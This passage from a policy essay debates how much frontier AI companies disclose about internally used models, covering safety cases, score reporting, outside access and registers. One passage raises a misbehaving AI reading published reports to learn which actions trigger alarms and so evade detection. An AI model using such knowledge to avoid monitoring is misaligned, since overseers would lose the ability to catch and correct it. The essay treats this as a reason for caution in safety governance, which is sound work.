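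His argument doesn't need every premise to be true. Even if a secret lasted only three months and disclosure made rivals a little faster, disclosure could still be worthwhile if the extra readers caught a serious mistake. People can accept most of his premises and still disagree with him because they weigh speeding up rivals against catching mistakes differently.

### What people at risk are owed

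METR's argument relies less on forecasts. A powerful model can harm people who have never used it, so a company that develops one in secret exposes them to risk without their knowledge or consent. METR concludes that the public deserves to know what the company is doing to reduce the risk, and that independent experts should examine those measures. It compares AI developers to researchers studying dangerous pathogens, who have to take strong precautions long before anyone deploys anything.

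This argument strongly supports telling the public about precautions, but it gives weaker support for telling them about each model. METR accepts that hiding a model's existence provides some security. It also says that a company needn't announce a new ability immediately, just as someone who finds a software flaw doesn't publish it the same day. A company could therefore do much of what METR asks by publishing its rules and letting experts check them, without mentioning a particular model.

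But METR adds that people have a right to understand technology that could radically change society, so that they can prepare and give their views. They can't do either for an ability they have never heard of. The comparison with software flaws suggests a compromise, since security researchers often give the maker a deadline, commonly 90 days, and then publish the flaw. If the 2027 developer had 90 days from the start of internal use, it would have to announce its model by 2 May, a month before its partners got access. METR doesn't propose such a deadline for models.

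### The case for telling only a few people

An opponent of disclosure can accept everything METR says about risk and still object to a public announcement. Most people can do very little about an unreleased model. Regulators, security experts and the people who maintain important software can do a lot, but a company can tell them privately. The others who would learn of the model from a public announcement are mainly people who can't help and people who might do harm.

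Competitors would be the first to benefit from a public announcement of an unreleased model. Charnock and colleagues note that details of a company's models could reveal a new pretraining run well before release, or a use for AI that nobody else has thought of. A competitor could also show the announcement to investors as evidence that more spending would pay off.

Announcing an unreleased model would also help thieves. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney, AI Frontiers, 2025) points out that a country trying to reach the frontier needs to steal an internal model, because a public one is already months old. The article describes five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. The first stops amateur hackers, and the fifth should stop the world's best. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 placed the model at only the second. Companies have tightened their security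 since then, but announcing a model they can't yet protect would still be reckless.

Some details are dangerous to publish even after a company has secured the weights. A description of how the company monitors staff would show a dishonest employee what to avoid, so Delaney and colleagues would put this information in a confidential annex. They also suggest that companies consider whether a misbehaving AI could read the published report. Information about which actions trigger an alarm might make such a model harder to catch.

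Charnock and colleagues worry that a company required to publish what it learns about its internal governance may avoid looking too closely for problems. The public would then receive more reports, but they would be less informative.

For these reasons, several researchers would tell some people more than others. Delaney and colleagues want regulators to get reports as complete as reasonably possible and the public to get redacted summaries. Stix and colleagues recommend "targeted transparency" for cleared staff and relevant government agencies. Kolt and Brass, in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, would also include recipients in industry and civil society.

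The private approach works only if someone who receives the information is able and willing to act on it. California has one adviser to read its summaries and little power to respond to them. Kokotajlo's imagined president would have plenty of power but would side with the company. Reporting to several governments reduces both problems, because a company would find it harder to win over California, New York and the European Commission at once.

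Acharya and Delaney also see a benefit in the delay before release. They call it an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can use a new model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get anything similar. Anthropic's programme for Mythos Preview put this idea into practice.

### Telling people about a model without sharing it

The adaptation buffer is a reason to delay access to a model, but not to hide its existence. Attackers can't use a model just because they have read about it. Defenders outside the programme might benefit from the news, since a hospital that expects a wave of new attacks can install updates sooner. Several of the other objections also change when the company announces a model without letting outsiders use it.

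| Objection | If the company only announces the model | If outsiders can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors catch up | They learn what is possible | They can also do research with it and train on its answers |
| Criminals misuse it | Little direct effect | The main danger, depending on filters and monitoring |
| Thieves target it | They learn that it is worth stealing | They also have accounts to steal |
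| Defenders lose their head start | No | Yes, once attackers get access |
| Someone learns to avoid the safeguards | Only if the company describes them | Users can find weaknesses by trial and error |

Announcing only a model's existence and main abilities avoids most of these dangers, but not the first or the third, which are both worse if the company's lead is large.

Some people think the public should also have access. The AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that the dangerous moment is when a company lets a model do AI research, because the model's goals could influence its successors' goals. Delaying public release after that point does little to stop a badly aligned successor. It also gives society less time to understand the technology and keeps the best tools from outside safety researchers. The essay suggests that companies should publicly release each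 model that is nearly able to automate AI research before using it for that research.

The essay concedes that release would probably increase misuse in the short term and help competitors do AI research, which it calls plausibly the biggest downside. It says only that Mythos Preview should probably have come out soon after training. Anthropic's partners were repairing flaws in major operating systems at the time, so an immediate release would have been a considerable risk.

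Its criticism of current law is more convincing. If a company has to publish a report only when it releases a model, it has an incentive to keep the model in-house to avoid reporting. A disclosure rule that starts with internal use would remove this incentive.

### Ball and Kokotajlo's proposals

In October 2024, Kokotajlo and Dean Ball published four proposals in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). Ball is a policy analyst who later joined the White House's science and technology office. The two had disagreed about SB 1047, an earlier Californian AI bill that the governor vetoed, so their agreement on transparency suggests that it could appeal to people with different views on regulation. They wanted companies to:

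- tell the public when they first observe a major new capability;
- publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow;
- publish safety cases, with redactions where necessary;
- protect whistleblowers.

Under one plan for disclosing new capabilities, a company would disclose only that it had reached one, not how it did so. The government's AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, could make the announcement without naming the company. People would learn, for instance, that AI could now break into well-defended networks, which is enough for a bank to start preparing. But they couldn't ask the company how it was guarding the model, because they wouldn't know which company it was. Competitors could easily guess, because only a few companies could have built the model and each could rule itself out.

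The company's own safety plan would define which capabilities counted, and the company could rewrite that plan. A company could also delay an announcement by testing late, since it can't report an ability it hasn't yet observed.

The table compares this plan with six other proposals.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who could check | What competitors gain | Easiest way to evade it | Who supports or opposes it |
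|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announce new capabilities | The company first observes one | CAISI, if it can test the model | News of what is possible | Test late, or redefine "major" | Ball and Kokotajlo support it |
| Publish the best internal scores | A set score on agreed tests | Embedded evaluators | The size and direction of the lead | Test a weaker version | Kokotajlo supports it; Charnock and colleagues want a few scores |
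| Give 10,000 researchers access | Internal use | The researchers, in part | Answers to learn from | Offer a weaker or very slow version | Kokotajlo supports it; competitive companies have reason to resist |
| Publish safety cases | Internal use of a riskier model | Evaluators and outside experts | Little, after redactions | Redact the main evidence | Ball and Kokotajlo support it; Anthropic publishes similar reports |
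| Publish the confidential state reports | Every three months | State officials | Little, if the reports stay general | Write less | Companies opposed this in California |
| Register large models | Training compute | Officials with computing records | Dates and sizes of training runs | Keep improving a listed model | EU law promises a list |
| Share perplexity scores | End of pretraining | A body that holds the test text | Progress in pretraining | Improve the model later | Pachocki supports it; Microsoft has published one comparison |

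### Publishing internal scores

Kokotajlo suggests that once a company reaches a certain score on agreed benchmarks, it should keep a public leaderboard of its best internal results. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report scores on a few tests of AI research and programming at each major internal update, or every 90 days if that is sooner.

Companies have usually reported scores honestly when outsiders could check them. Epoch AI tested models released between 2023 and 2025 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and most of its results closely matched the developers' own. Outsiders cannot run this check on an unreleased model, so an embedded evaluator would have to confirm both the score and that the company had tested its best model.

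Honest scores can also become uninformative. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that their suggested tests may soon be too easy for the strongest models. If an internal model scored 99 per cent and the public one 98, readers would see almost no difference, even if the internal model was much better at research. Delaney and colleagues suggest other measures, such as the share of real programming tasks a model can complete in the company's own code, or how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI compared with those designed by people. The public would learn more about internal use from these measures, but publishing them would also reveal more to competitors about how the company works.

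Pachocki's proposal to share perplexity scores would help less with public understanding, since a fall of a few hundredths means nothing to most people. It could help companies and governments that want to agree on a limit, if an independent body kept the test text secret and scored every model the same way. Otherwise a company could train on similar text, or keep its score just within the limit and put more effort into later training, which the score doesn't measure.

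### Letting outsiders use internal models

Kokotajlo would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model a company is still using internally. The researchers could look for dangerous behaviour, discover abilities the company hadn't tested, and do safety research that staff have no time for.

A group this large couldn't keep the model secret. Even if each researcher had only a 0.01 per cent chance of leaking its existence in any month, the chance of at least one leak over four months would be about 98 per cent. The company might as well announce it first. Monitoring would make misuse less likely, but it would have to work far better than Anthropic's controls did when contractors obtained a key to Mythos Preview.

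*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* proposes giving researchers at competing companies access to unreleased models. Suppose Anthropic builds an excellent coding model and Google DeepMind has better scientific data. DeepMind could then combine Anthropic's model with its own data and might build the better scientific AI. Anthropic would gain no lead from having the best research tool, so it would have less reason to rush to build one. Before OpenAI put the prototype that attacked Hugging Face through a hacking evaluation, rival safety teams could also have tested it.

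The incentive is clever, but the essay admits that sharing could speed up AI overall at first by helping weaker companies catch up. Companies would still want strong coding models because customers pay for them. A company could evade the rule by giving competitors a weakened model or charging extremely high prices. To detect a weakened model, an inspector would have to compare it with the one staff use, and the essay says the US government doesn't have enough technical capacity for this.

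Kokotajlo's group has since proposed a much more radical *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*. It would let the public see almost all frontier research immediately, including code and experiments, and let anyone buy computing time to study unfinished models. The weights would stay inside guarded data centres. Outgoing data would be limited to about one megabyte per second, so a thief using the whole connection would need 58 days to copy out a hypothetical five-terabyte model.

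The plan is part of a proposed agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. By its very rough estimate, 67 per cent of algorithmic advances would leak to secret projects under full openness, compared with 47 per cent under a system of auditors and redacted reports and 14 per cent if researchers had to stay inside a sealed site. The plan still calls for full openness, on the grounds that bad regulation is a greater danger than secret projects. Planned Obsolescence likes the idea but calls it "a very tall order", because companies would lose most of their valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China.

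### Safety cases and confidential reports

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Delaney and colleagues want each one to address whether a model has the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. An argument that the model isn't capable enough will weaken as models improve, while one that relies on the company's controls needs regular testing by people trying to beat those controls. Readers of a published safety case could see which of these arguments a company relied on and what it considered the best objection to its own conclusion.

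Delaney and colleagues would require a new report within 14 days of any change that undermines the old safety case. If the 2027 model undermined that case when staff began using it on 1 February, the regulator would have a report by 15 February, more than ten weeks before the April summaries that state law requires. If a public summary appeared the same day, people would learn of the model 106 days before the partners got access.

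The proposed standard would require a company to show that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of AI systems already available to the public. This comparison is sensible, but it has a weakness, because the standard becomes easier to meet whenever any company releases a more dangerous model.

Outside experts can find a gap in a published argument more easily than they can find false evidence. To address this, Kokotajlo would let employees criticise the safety case on social media without asking the company first. This would require few resources and might deter a company from publishing claims that its engineers knew were wrong. Staff could also say that something important had been redacted without revealing what it was.

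A quicker option is to publish more of the reports that California already receives and New York soon will. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies publish these reports with the sensitive parts removed. If a law required this, though, companies might write less in the originals, and the regulator could learn less than before. Requiring separate versions for the regulator and the public, with a minimum content, would help. The minimum could be the four disclosures that Charnock and colleagues consider most important: the worrying behaviours a company monitors and its planned responses, the areas where its internal models are ahead, its safeguards, and how much humans review training. An official who had both versions could object if the public one was misleading.

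### A register of large models

A public register would be the simplest way to tell people that a model exists, though it would give the least detail about each one. An entry could give the company, the approximate training compute, the date of first internal use and whether outsiders have access. It needn't include test scores or safeguards. Competitors would learn roughly when a large training run took place, but they can already infer some of this from data centres.

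The main difficulty, as with the EU's promised list, is deciding what counts as a new model. A company could also train a smaller model that fell below the compute threshold but was very good at research. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers, not particular models. A law could identify companies by size and then require each of them to list every model that does substantial internal work, regardless of training compute. Officials would still need inspections or embedded evaluators to discover a model that a company had left out.

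### What companies might accept

Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* describes a growing group of experts, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who want more transparency. Some companies partly agree. In *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, Anthropic supported legal requirements for public safety frameworks and system cards, partly because they would help lawmakers decide whether stricter rules are necessary. But its proposal would require a system card "at the time of deployment", or when a company adds a substantial new capability to an existing model. If deployment means release, as it does in California law, a company could use a new model internally without publishing a card.

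Amodei's later call for mandatory risk assessments before internal use goes further. A company that already writes such an assessment could publish a short summary with little extra work. It would have more to lose from sharing the model with competitors or opening its research to everyone. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* expects leading companies and large parts of the US executive branch to oppose those steps. Even modest rules could meet resistance, as the plan to publish California's summaries did.
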